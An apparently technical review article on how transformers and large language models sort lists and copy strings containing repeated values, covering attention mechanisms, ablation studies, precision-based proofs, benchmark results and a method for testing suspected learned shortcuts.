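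The causal model did worse, which is odd because its lists always had ten elements and it could use its earlier output. Qi and Zhong suspect that this extra information hurt its performance. Early in training, the causal model developed the attention pattern of the next-larger-value rule, and it then moved only partway to the second algorithm. At the end of training, it spread its attention evenly over the digits 0 to 4 but still favoured larger numbers among 5 to 9.

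To check this, they changed the model so that the last number written no longer affected its attention. Accuracy rose to 100%, and the loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003. This is strong evidence that the simple rule was hurting the model's performance, because removing information normally makes a model worse.

### Keeping track of copies with two layers

A model that writes one number at a time can also handle duplicates correctly. *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (Awasthi and Gupta, 2023) proves that two layers with two attention heads each are enough. The construction determines whether the answer so far contains fewer copies of a number than the input does, without counting the copies.

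The first layer marks each number as part of the input or part of the answer. In the second layer, one head attends to all the copies of the last number written, with input copies contributing +1 and written copies −1. If the input has c copies and the answer has w so far, the average is approximately

(c − w) / (c + w)

This signal is positive while the answer is missing a copy and 0 once it has them all. The other head finds the next larger number, which the model writes when the first signal reaches 0.

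The formula also shows why many copies are harder to sort than two. With two copies in the input and one in the answer, the signal is 1/3. With 50 in the input and 49 in the answer, it is only 1/99, so a small disturbance can hide the last copy. A network that works this way should make its errors towards the end of long runs of equal values, and a test with two copies of each value could easily miss them.

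*In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Daneshmand, 2026) proves that transformers with fixed weights can approximately sort lists of any length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

### Closely spaced values and the luck of the seed

Gatmiry and colleagues studied small gaps between values in lists without duplicates. They used ablation, removing part of a trained network and measuring its accuracy again, to distinguish networks that need both attention layers from those that need only one.

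Removing the first attention layer made every network fail. Removing the second left full-sequence accuracy at 100% in some networks and reduced it to about 0% in the others, with almost nothing in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that stayed accurate single-stage and the others two-stage.

The two-stage networks also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while the single-stage networks did not. Gatmiry and colleagues trace this difference to the gaps between consecutive values in the sorted list. If a list contains K different random numbers from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and each gap is 1 with probability K/N. The table gives both quantities for N = 256.

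| Length of list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1 | 100% |

A random list of 16 has 15 gaps, so it contains about one pair of consecutive integers on average. Training therefore provides plenty of practice with a single small gap, but practically none with a whole row of them. There are 241 sets of 16 consecutive integers between 1 and 256, from 1–16 to 241–256, and about 1.0 × 10²⁵ sets of 16 different integers in all. The probability that a random list is consecutive is therefore

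241 / (1.0 × 10²⁵) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

Gatmiry and colleagues trained each network on about 246 million lists, so the expected number of lists made up of consecutive integers was around 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. But a list of 256 different integers from 1 to 256 is always made up of consecutive integers. A network that cannot sort a shuffled list of the integers from 41 to 56 will probably fail on very long lists for the same reason. Small gaps between values can therefore cause failures that seem to be due to length, and a tester can find this problem without making the lists longer.

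Measurements of attention support this explanation. At the training length, the first layer of a single-stage network gave noticeable weight to about 3.6 numbers at each step, so later parts of the network had to select the right one. In two-stage networks, each layer concentrated on about 1.5 numbers. On lists eight times as long, the first-layer figure rose to 8.7 in single-stage networks but only to 3.1 in two-stage ones.

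In most two-stage networks, the first attention layer alone was enough when the next number was only 1 higher, while wide gaps depended on the second layer. For intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to set an upper limit for the search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended to a number between the last one written and the chosen one.

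Every network, single-stage or two-stage, handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it, although two-stage networks usually handled wider gaps. Training on longer lists made single-stage networks better at small gaps, and with a training length of 64, even they could sort consecutive integers. But long lists contain few wide gaps, and the widest gap that the networks could handle shrank. A test should therefore also include lists with a wide gap, such as a shuffled mixture of 1 to 8 and 249 to 256, which has one gap of 241.

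Small changes to the starting weights determined whether networks became two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues normally drew the starting weights of both layers with a standard deviation of 0.01, which made about a quarter of the networks two-stage. Raising this to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 networks two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer made none two-stage. They suggest that the layer with larger starting weights learns faster, so a strong first layer can solve the task before the second contributes.

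Whether a network is single-stage or two-stage also depends on the task and the network's size. Nearly all the networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, every network with vectors of length 32 was two-stage, and none with vectors of length 80 was.

A network that uses only one layer can still sort long lists, as all the single-stage networks did when Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads. The ablation result therefore predicts failures only within a particular design, and a tester still has to run the lists with small gaps between values.

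### A task on which the pattern reverses

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to output only the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096. This time they allowed duplicates, because a single attention layer can find a minimum without counting copies. Some networks were again single-stage and others two-stage, but now the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

Two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage networks did better on these lists but worse on some lists with duplicates. Only about 3% of random training lists contained a duplicate, so training did little to correct these errors.

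Gatmiry and colleagues suggest a reason why duplicates are difficult. Suppose the minimum occurs once and has attention score a₁, while the second-smallest number occurs n times and each copy has score a₂. If the other numbers get negligible weight, the softmax function gives the minimum the share

exp(a₁) / (exp(a₁) + n · exp(a₂))

The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if exp(a₁) > n · exp(a₂). Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

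a₁ − a₂ > log n

The margin needed to give the minimum half the attention is 0 for one copy, 2.7 for 15 copies and 6.9 for 1,000. To give it 99%, the margin must be 4.6 larger in each case.

A network with a margin of 2 would favour the minimum over seven copies of the next number but not over eight, because exp(2) is about 7.4. Crossing this threshold does not always cause an error, since later layers may still recover the right answer, but testers have good reason to increase the number of copies step by step. The condition also applies to sorting, where a list may contain a single copy of the correct next number and many copies of a larger one.

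### What training on distinct values leaves untested

Researchers studying how a network's weights implement sorting often exclude repeated values to simplify the task. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer networks on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. They found that the sorting procedure dep

ended on the gaps between neighbouring values in the sorted training lists. When the lists were uniformly random, with an average gap of 4.7, the two attention heads divided the numbers into separate ranges. When training favoured closely spaced lists, with an average gap of 2.2, one head eventually covered all the numbers and the other made only small adjustments.

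The specialised network, trained on close numbers, had a considerably higher loss on ordinary lists than the ordinary network had on close numbers. The ordinary network also had trouble with wide gaps. Urdshals and Urdshals divided its attention patterns into regions according to the numbers involved. The regions that mattered only for wide gaps each accounted for less than 0.5% of the training data and had average losses between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 in the common regions.

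None of this shows how such a network would handle repeated values, where the gap is 0. The attention pattern suppresses the last number written, so after writing one 10, the network would presumably skip a second 10. A perfect score on lists without repeats also doesn't show whether the same design could learn to track copies, or how many it could handle.

Awasthi and Gupta included repeats by training transformers on lists of up to 20 numbers drawn with replacement from 1 to 100. Of these lists, 80% had only two to five numbers. The networks correctly sorted every test list of the lengths used in training, but less than 1% of lists of 100 numbers. Neither 160 times as much training data nor six times as many layers changed this.

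In this test, longer lists also contain more repetition. About 10% of random lists of five numbers contain a repeat, whereas a list of 100 has about 63 distinct values on average. Either length or repetition could therefore explain the fall in accuracy. To control repetition, Awasthi and Gupta built further test lists by choosing different numbers at random and repeating each one r times, with r from 2 to 5. For example, a list of 20 with r = 5 contains four distinct numbers, each appearing five times. Comparing lists of the same length with different values of r separates the effect of repetition from that of length, although the number of distinct values also changes.

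A training experiment suggests that repetition was part of the problem. Awasthi and Gupta trained a network on sorting together with an easier task, finding the number that follows a given one in sorted order. The network sorted 52.4% of lists of 100 correctly, and this rose to 92.6% when 10% of its training lists had extra repetition. A network trained with the extra repetition but without the easier task still scored close to 0. They also tried a counting task, in which the network had to identify which of two numbers occurred less often. This made length generalisation worse than having no extra task, even though sorting with duplicates seems to require something like counting.

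### Numbers made of several tokens

In the networks described so far, each number is a single token. Language models often split a number into several tokens, which allows a different kind of error. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with about 10 million weights to sort lists of four numbers, which it read and wrote digit by digit. Each number had three or four digits, and in two thirds of the lists all four numbers shared at least their first digit.

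The model sometimes assembled new numbers from parts of the inputs. If a list contains 6589 and 6682, for example, the answer may contain 6582 and 6689 instead, in the correct order.

Zhao and colleagues then tested lists in which the second and last digits of two numbers give different orders. In 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, the second digits correctly put 6589 before 6682, but the last digits would reverse them. In 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999, the second and last digits give the same order. The model mixed up numbers in 6.63% of lists of the first kind and 3.61% of the second. Its total error rate on ordinary test lists was 1.7%.

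Some of these errors may have occurred because Zhao and colleagues picked each digit at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. This affects both kinds of list, so it does not explain the difference between them. A tester who wants to know which procedure a model has learned should always take the most likely token, or report results for both methods.

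### Sorting by large language models

Herbold built *SortBench* from 18 types of list. The three basic types are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, decimals in the same range, and English words. The nine advanced types include negative numbers, random strings, words for numbers, and values from very narrow ranges, such as whole numbers between 10,000,000 and 10,001,000. None of these twelve types contains duplicates. The last six are diagnostic variants of the basic types, three in which the list is already in order and three in which every item appears exactly twice.

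Each type has ten lists at each of eight lengths, from 2 to 256 items. The table gives the average order and faithfulness scores for four of the seven models. The averages weight each list by its length, so the lists of 256 items account for half of every score.

| Model | Order, basic | Faithfulness, basic | Order, diagnostic | Faithfulness, diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
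| GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.998 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.989 | 0.709 | 0.980 | 0.803 |

All four models were better at putting items in order than at preserving them. Llama 3.1 is the clearest case, since its lists were in nearly perfect order but had many missing or added items. Most of its errors came from the lists of 256 items.

The diagnostic averages combine the lists of duplicates with lists that were already in order, so the higher scores do not show that duplicates make sorting easier. Herbold concludes that duplicates did not easily confuse GPT-4o. For o3-mini, faithfulness fell on long lists of duplicated English words, but also on long lists of random strings and very small decimals. These items all take many tokens, so Herbold attributes the errors to the amount of text rather than to repetition.

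Lists in which every value appears exactly twice are also a weak test. A procedure that deleted duplicates, sorted what remained and wrote each item twice would get a perfect score on these lists, yet it would fail on [3, 1, 3, 2]. Ruling it out requires a list in which some values appear more often than others.

Closely spaced numbers caused GPT-4o less trouble than negative numbers or random strings did. But *SortBench* does not vary the gap separately from the length, so its longer lists are also more crowded, as in the tests of small networks. Two random whole numbers between 0 and 1,000 are more than 300 apart on average, while neighboring values in a sorted list of 256 different ones are about 4 apart.

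*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) later tested language models on sorting two to five decimals in ascending or descending order. The models could not use tools, and only exact matches counted as correct. However, the lists are so short that no value can occur more than five times.

Much stronger models have since replaced those Herbold tested, so the *SortBench* scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. A test of repetition in those models could compare lists of 256 whole numbers, in which some values occur once, others twice and a few 20 or 50 times, with lists of the same length and token count but no repeats. If the model loses items equally often in both, list length is the more likely cause. If it loses more in the repetitive lists, the tester can check whether the missing items are mostly extra copies of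 the most common values.

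## Copying strings with repeated content

To copy a string, a model only has to find the next input token at each step and stop at the end. It never has to compare two values, so copying looks easier than sorting. But repetition can obscure how much of the input the model has already copied, which makes it difficult both to find the next token and to stop in the right place.

### Two ways to find the next token

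A model that copies by context takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same tokens in the input and writes the token that follows them. A model that copies by position keeps track of how many tokens it has written and copies the token at the next position in the input. The table shows both methods on the string abacabd, with a context of three letters.

| Copy so far | Last three letters | Where they occur in the input | Letter after them | Letter at the next place |
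|---|---|---|---|---|
| aba | aba | places 1–3 | c | place 4: c |
| abac | bac | places 2–4 | a | place 5: a |
| abaca | aca | places 3–5 | b | place 6: b |
| abacab | cab | places 4–6 | d | place 7: d |
| abacabd | abd | places 5–7 | none, so stop | place 8: none, so stop |

The two methods agree at every step because each group of three letters occurs only once. The same is true of the first three letters if the context includes the marker before the string. A context of two letters would not be enough because ab occurs twice, first before an a and later before a d.

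In the string abababaa, aba occurs three times, twice before a b and once before an a. A model that copies by context and gives each match the same weight will write b after aba every time. It therefore gets the last letter wrong, and because it never writes the final baa, it never reaches the end of the string.

In abababab, every match leads to the right letter, and the only problem is when to stop. The string bab occurs three times, twice before an a and once at the end. Likewise, in bbbbbbbb, the string bbb occurs six times, five times before another b and once at the end. A longer context helps little here, because even a string of seven b's occurs in two places.

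Copying by position gives the right answer for every string, but it is awkward for a transformer. Suppose the input has n letters and b marker tokens separate it from the copy. When the model is about to write letter k, the last token is letter k − 1 of the copy, which is n + b − 1 places after letter k of the input. With three markers, this distance is 9 for a string of 7 letters and 1,002 for a string of 1,000. RoPE makes it easy to attend to a token at a fixed distance, but this distance is fixed only within one copy and changes with the length of the input, so the model must find that length first.

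Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with no positional encoding, or with one that depends only on distances, fails to copy at least one string of five or fewer zeros and ones. They also prove that two layers with RoPE are enough to copy strings up to a length that depends on how large the weights may be. A model with many layers therefore has the capacity to copy by position, but whether it does so depends on training.

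### From induction heads to repeated n-grams

Researchers found copying by context inside language models before anyone tested it with repetitive strings. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied "induction heads" in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and increase the predicted probability of the token that followed it.

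Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this idea into a copying algorithm with a guarantee. An n-gram is a group of n neighbouring tokens. They construct a two-layer transformer that copies any string perfectly as long as no n-gram occurs in it twice, so its error rate is at most the probability of a repeated n-gram. For random strings of length L over D symbols, they show that

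P(some n-gram occurs twice) < L² / Dⁿ

For 300 random lowercase letters and n = 5, this is 300²/26⁵, or 0.8%. For 300 random zeros and ones, the same guarantee requires n = 24. Five-symbol contexts are useless there because only 32 exist, and each occurs about nine times.

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with about 160 million parameters on random strings of letters to test whether trained networks copy in this way. The best model used Hard-ALiBi, an encoding that limits some attention heads to the last few tokens and lets the others attend to all tokens without regard to position. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, this model copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly.

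The researchers then overwrote one n-gram in each test string with a copy of another. Accuracy hardly changed for duplicates of up to four letters, but it fell for longer ones. A network that matches the last five letters would behave like this, because two places that share only four letters still differ in the fifth. Testing at twenty times the training length had not exposed this shortcut because repeats are rare in random strings. Even at 1,000 letters, only about 4% of them contain a repeated five-letter sequence.

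Repeated words do not always make copying harder. Jelassi and colleagues also asked pretrained language models to copy passages of web text, both in their original order and with the words shuffled. The models copied the shuffled passages less accurately, even though each word occurred just as many times. In ordinary text, a model can often guess the next word from the usual patterns of the language, which probably makes up for some ambiguity about where it is in the passage.

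The gap between unique and repeated tokens widens on longer inputs. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) suggest a general reason. They describe algorithms in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjecture that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, so a network will work on longer inputs if that program does.

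When all the tokens in a string differ, a very short program can copy it at any length by finding the last written token in the input and writing the one that follows it. This program is wrong when tokens repeat, and a correct one requires arithmetic on positions. Guo and colleagues note that, in studies of this kind, copying tasks were easy without repeated tokens and hard with them.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, which linked success on longer inputs to the counting language C-RASP, supports the same division with a proof. According to Wen and colleagues, it shows that copying with repeats is difficult to express in C-RASP. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, note that the proof covers absolute positional encodings and relies on idealised assumptions. The proof is therefore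 a reason to expect failures on long repetitive strings, but it cannot be used to predict how a particular language model will do at a particular length.

### Large language models on repetitive strings

Wen and colleagues tested five large language models between 11 and 14 June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. They ran Gemini at its low thinking level, and DeepSeek and Qwen with thinking switched off. They ran the first three tests in the table on all five models, and the fourth on only GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

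| Test | What the model copies | Length | Inputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive strings | two symbols in nested repeats | 128 to 4,095 symbols, in five ranges | 250 |
| Imbalanced strings | two letters, one of them about 95% of the total | 128 to 4,095 letters, in five ranges | 250 |
| Python lists | measurements that repeat in a cycle | 200, 300, 400 or 500 values | 200 |
| Repeated blocks | a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, repeated, with random flips | 1,000 letters | 800 |

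Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings and lists, even though all the inputs fit easily in its context window. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

The fall with length is weak evidence about the method, because any constant rate of slips would produce it.

The imbalanced test may also have been harder than intended because its input has spaces between the letters, while the instructions tell the model not to add spaces. The scoring program ignores spaces, so it accepts answers with or without them. But a model that leaves them out has to write tokens that contain several letters, and these don't correspond one to one with the input tokens.

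The Python lists mainly test whether a model stops copying at the right point. Each list repeats one cycle exactly, so a context that covers a whole cycle always leads to the right next value. A list of 300 values with a cycle of five contains 60 identical cycles, and a model that copies by matching context has the same context in the 60th cycle as in the 59th, so it can't use that context to determine when to stop. This test is also the closest to everyday use, since people ask language models to turn columns of readings into code.

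The repeated blocks give the clearest evidence that repetition itself causes errors, because the length and the alphabet stay the same. Wen and colleagues varied the share of letters flipped from 2% to at most 25%. For all three models and all four block lengths, accuracy fell as they flipped fewer letters and so left more of the blocks intact.

A string with fewer flips can be harder to copy, even though it has fewer irregular letters, because those letters also serve as landmarks. In a 1,000-letter string, about 20 letters are irregular at a flip rate of 2%, compared with 250 at 25%. Suppose the string is made of four-letter blocks and a model finds its place by matching the last 20 letters. At a flip rate of 25%, those 20 letters contain about five flips, whose pattern usually occurs nowhere else in the string. At 2%, they contain no flip about two thirds of the time, and then they match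 more than 150 other places. Nearly all of those places continue with the regular letter, so the model will write that letter even where the input has a flipped one.

### Signs of a mixture of both methods

Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models combine the two methods. The weights of most of these models are not public, so the team trained small transformers and looked for evidence in those.

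The networks were first trained on uniformly random strings of 1 to 100 zeros and ones. They copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on imbalanced strings. Copying by context would produce this result, because the same ten-symbol stretch rarely appears twice in a uniformly random string but often does in an imbalanced one.

Training on imbalanced strings fixed most of these errors within the training lengths, but not all. To find the source of the rest, Wen and colleagues examined a two-layer RoPE network on a string of 100 symbols that it had failed to copy. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the input, whatever symbol the network was writing. These markers have fixed positions relative to the start of the input or the copy, so attending to them can help track how much of the string has been copied, which copying by position requires. Other attention in that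 layer went to tokens at a fixed distance from the current one, which is typical of an induction head.

In the second layer, where the network has to select one source symbol, attention fell on the correct place but also on wrong places nearby, at regular intervals. The network seems to have tracked its approximate position but confused the correct place with similar stretches nearby.

On strings longer than any in training, the network's attention to the markers became patchy and eventually broke down. Its ability to track position therefore seems to have been tied to the lengths used in training. This would explain why accuracy falls both with more repetition, which interferes with matching contexts, and with greater length, which disrupts position tracking.

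This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from attention maps of a very small network, and such maps show where attention goes but not whether the output depends on it. A stronger test would block attention to the markers and check whether the network then fails mainly on strings with ambiguous contexts. Gatmiry and colleagues used this kind of ablation to distinguish the two kinds of sorting network.

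### Overruns, early stops and empty replies

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues published a test that includes random strings of matching length as a control, which Wen and colleagues' tests of large models lacked. They tested six variants of four models: Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking disabled, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low and medium thinking, and GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and medium reasoning. Each variant copied strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. The strings were uniformly random, made of blocks averaging 101 letters, or made of one repeated letter. Each variant had 50 trials for each combination of length and string type.

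The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on repetitive ones, so neither length alone nor a general inability to follow the instructions can explain the failures. The scoring was also fairly lenient. If a reply contained several lines of letters, the program chose the one closest in length to the correct answer.

Guo and colleagues detail three kinds of failure by Qwen3.5 in copying strings of 300 identical letters. When asked to copy 300 b's, it produced 79,984 characters, about 267 times the correct length. At four letters per token, that is 19,996 tokens, just under the test's limit of 20,000, so the model would probably have continued without the limit. It stopped too soon when given 300 i's, and it returned nothing for another such string.

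Empty replies were common for this model.

| Strings | Empty replies from Qwen3.5 | Share of 250 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0% |
| Blocks averaging 101 letters | 43 | 17% |
| One repeated letter | 69 | 28% |

If technical faults had caused these replies, the faults should have affected random strings as well. But an empty reply doesn't show how the model copies, because it contains no copy. The overrun is more informative, because a model that copies by context would make exactly this mistake, since nearly every match for a run of b's is followed by another b.

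A different failure occurs when a user asks a model to repeat a single word many times. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that models often drift into unrelated text. They link this to attention sinks, where the first token of a sequence receives far more attention than the others. An overrun and a drift into unrelated text may therefore have different causes, so a tester should record them separately.

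### Why a long run can hide the stopping point

Guo and colleagues also explain why identical tokens are difficult for attention in particular. Attention returns a weighted average of value vectors. Most current positional encodings affect only the weights, so in the first layer all the b's have the same value vector, and moving attention from one b to another doesn't change the average. Only the weight on some other token, such as a marker, can indicate how much of the string has been copied.

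That weight changes very little from one step to the next. Suppose the input consists of 1,000 b's, the prompt adds three markers, and attention is spread equally over all tokens. When the model is about to write the last b, the sequence has 2,002 tokens, so each marker gets 1/2,002 of the attention. One step later, when the model should stop, each marker gets 1/2,003. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, both fractions round to the same value.

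Rounding is also the basis of Guo and colleagues' proof that some transformers cannot copy long runs. Attention adds up one contribution from each token, and they assume that the network adds from left to right and rounds after every addition. In bfloat16, adding 1 repeatedly gives 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 256. The format cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 and the sum stops growing. A format with p bits has at most 2ᵖ different numbers, so any sum of identical contributions stops changing after at most 2ᵖ additions.

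Once the sums in the first layer are stuck, each further b produces the same vector as the one before. The second layer then receives identical contributions too, and after at most 2ᵖ more tokens its sums also get stuck. In a network with D layers and no positional encoding, this process ends after at most

D · 2ᵖ

identical tokens. From then on, one more b leaves the scores for the next token exactly as they were.

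Suppose such a network has to copy a run of L b's, where L is greater than this threshold. After L − 1 letters it should write another b, and after L letters it should stop. But the two situations differ only by one b at the end, so the network does the same thing in both. It either stops one letter too soon or keeps writing b's until it runs out of room. Making the network wider does not help, because the threshold depends only on the number of layers and the precision.

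The proof covers three position schemes:

- no positional encoding at all, known as NoPE
- ALiBi, which lowers the attention score of a token in proportion to its distance, if the network computes each penalty by adding a fixed step to the previous one and rounding
- Hard-ALiBi, if the heads with a limited view see at most 2ᵖ tokens

The second case depends on the same effect as the sums. Once the penalty is large enough, adding another small step doesn't change it, so all distant tokens get the same penalty. The proof does not apply if the network computes the penalty by multiplying the distance by the step, and it does not cover RoPE, which most large language models use.

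The threshold is also very high at ordinary precision. For six layers and 16 bits, it is 6 · 2¹⁶, or 393,216 tokens. A network may get stuck much earlier, as the example of 256 shows, but the proof does not guarantee this. Real hardware usually adds in a different order and often keeps more bits for the running sum. Guo and colleagues do not settle whether the argument extends to other ways of adding. The proof therefore cannot explain why Qwen3.5 failed on 300 b's, although the overrun looks just like the behaviour it predicts.

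Meyer and colleagues use finite precision in another way, by counting outputs. If a network represents each token by d numbers of size at most r and cannot distinguish differences below ε, then prompts of m tokens can lead to at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so beyond some length there are strings that no prompt of m tokens can produce. For prompts of any length, they prove that almost all strings beyond a certain threshold are out of reach, and they offer this as the reason why copying can work almost perfectly up to some length and then fail abruptly.

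However, a counting argument cannot explain why models have trouble with repetition. Only 26 of the 26³⁰⁰ lowercase strings of length 300 repeat a single letter throughout, so a bound on the total number of outputs does not prevent a model from copying them. The models that fail on these 26 strings can copy random strings of the same length.

### Small transformers trained on long runs

A network might fail on long runs because its training data contained few of them. To rule out this explanation, Guo and colleagues trained small transformers mostly on repetitive strings of 1 to 2,000 letters. Of the training strings, 80% consisted of blocks with various average lengths, 10% consisted of one repeated letter, and 10% were uniformly random.

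The networks had six layers and differed only in their positional encoding. Guo and colleagues tested NoPE, RoPE, Hard-ALiBi, directly computed ALiBi and the sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer, which adds a fixed pattern of waves to the token vectors. The table gives full-sequence accuracy, including the end marker, for strings of 1,993 letters. Each figure is the average over three seeds, with 96 strings per seed.

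| Positional encoding | Random | Blocks averaging 101 letters | One repeated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Guo and colleagues measured these scores under teacher forcing, which does not inflate full-sequence accuracy. The test lengths were within the training range, so a failure to generalise to longer inputs does not explain them.

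A lack of training examples cannot explain the failures on strings of one repeated letter. There are only 52,000 such strings (26 letters times 2,000 lengths). They made up a tenth of the 2.6 to 4.6 million strings each network was trained on, so each one appeared five to nine times on average. A network could in principle have passed this part of the test by memorising the answers.

Hard-ALiBi has the only perfect score on random strings but one of the steepest falls in accuracy as repetition increases. It also allowed Jelassi and colleagues' network to copy strings at twenty times the training length. Heads that see only the last few tokens are well suited to building a context, so this design makes copying by context easy to learn but doesn't help the network track its place. A developer who chose among the five encodings by accuracy on random strings would pick Hard-ALiBi, although RoPE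 and ALiBi both do much better on blocks and on single repeated letters.

When copying a string of one repeated letter, the network can fail only by predicting the end marker too early or by missing it at the end. Guo and colleagues measured these two errors separately in another network, which had two layers and a variant of rotary encoding. On strings of 2,000 letters, it predicted every letter correctly in all three seeds but never predicted the end marker where the copy should have stopped. Token accuracy for such a string is 2,000 out of 2,001, or 99.95%, while full-sequence accuracy is zero.

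RoPE's scores varied widely between seeds. Their standard deviation is 36.7 percentage points, which is more than their average. For three scores to have this average and standard deviation, one network must have copied about 68% of the identical strings correctly, and the other two fewer than 10% each.

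## Telling a shortcut from other causes of failure

Suppose a model sorts random lists perfectly but fails on half of the lists with many repeats. It may have learned a shortcut, but the cause could also be the tokeniser, an output limit or a mistake in the scoring program. The tester can check the shortcut explanation by writing the suspected shortcut as a program and using it to predict the model's errors:

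1. Write a program that carries out the suspected shortcut and gives an exact output for every allowed input.
2. Generate new test inputs and run both this program and a correct one on them. Separate the inputs on which the two programs agree from those on which they differ.
3. Run the model on all the inputs.
4. Compare the model's answers with the shortcut program's output in both groups.

If the model follows the shortcut, it should be right wherever the programs agree and give the predicted wrong answer wherever they differ. Predicting the exact wrong answer is a much stricter test than predicting only that the model will fail, because a list of ten numbers has a huge number of possible wrong answers. A model with some other problem would rarely give the predicted one by chance.

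The inputs on which the programs agree matter too. Suppose the tester suspects the next-larger-value rule, and the model fails on 90% of lists with repeats. If the model also fails on 90% of lists without repeats, the rule cannot be the cause, because the rule sorts those lists correctly. The test inputs also have to be new, since a program written to fit certain errors will match those errors.

### Adding one to a binary number

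Adding one to a binary number changes the 1s at the end to 0s and the 0 just before them to a 1, so 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). If every digit is a 1, the answer gains a digit, so 111 becomes 1000. Programmers can write this as a recursive function, which applies itself to a smaller part of the problem. If the number ends in 1, the function changes that 1 to a 0 and adds one to the rest. The recursion depth is the number of 1s at the end.

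Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers on this task with numbers up to 131,072. Some networks read and wrote the digits from left to right, and others in reverse. To find out how a network worked, the researchers interfered with it while it was writing. The left-to-right network recovered when they changed digits it had already written. But when they changed the positional encoding of the digit before the point where the 0s begin, it immediately wrote a 1 followed by 0s, so it relied more on position than on the digits themselves.

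In the reconstructed method, the network computes how long the answer must be and which digits at the start stay the same. It copies those digits, writes a 1, and fills the remaining places with 0s. For 1011, it copies the first 1, writes another 1, and adds two 0s, giving 1100.

This method has no correct way to handle a number made up only of 1s, because there is no 0 to turn into a 1. The natural-order network failed on all of these numbers, which are the cases of maximum recursion depth. In 91% of all its errors, the answer had one 0 too few, such as 100 instead of 1000.

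Zhang and colleagues describe the 91% as correctly predicted failures, which is slightly generous. The reconstructed method predicts that the network will fail on these numbers, but not what it will write instead. The researchers seem to have found the missing 0 by looking at the outputs. A stricter test would have added that detail to the program and tried it on new numbers.

Only 17 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072 consist entirely of 1s in binary, so a random test would rarely include one. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) argue in a longer version of the study, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, that nobody can identify such cases without first understanding the learned algorithm. This claim is too strong for this task, since a number that causes a carry through every digit is an obvious structured input to test. It is more convincing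 for networks whose methods are less like what a programmer would write.

The same researchers also trained networks to list the letters in a tree. In the tree a(c)(t), "a" is at the top, with "c" below it on the left and "t" below it on the right. A preorder traversal lists the top letter first and gives "act", while an inorder traversal lists the left branch first and gives "cat". The networks handled preorder on new trees but failed completely at inorder. In preorder, they mostly attended to the letters and ignored the brackets. Copying the letters in their written order gives the correct preorder answer for every tree, so it is a general algorithm for that task, even though it looks like a shortcut.

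### Loop lengths in the Collatz sequence

The Collatz sequence halves a number if it is even and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to compute many steps of the sequence at once. Starting from an odd number, the network has to apply the odd rule until the result is even, then halve until the result is odd again. For example:

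53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5

Starting from 53 takes one odd step and four halvings (53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5), so the correct output is 5. Starting from 7 takes three odd steps and one halving (7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13). A program would use two loops, one that runs k times for the odd steps and one that runs h times for the halvings. A random odd number has loop lengths k and h with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺ʰ.

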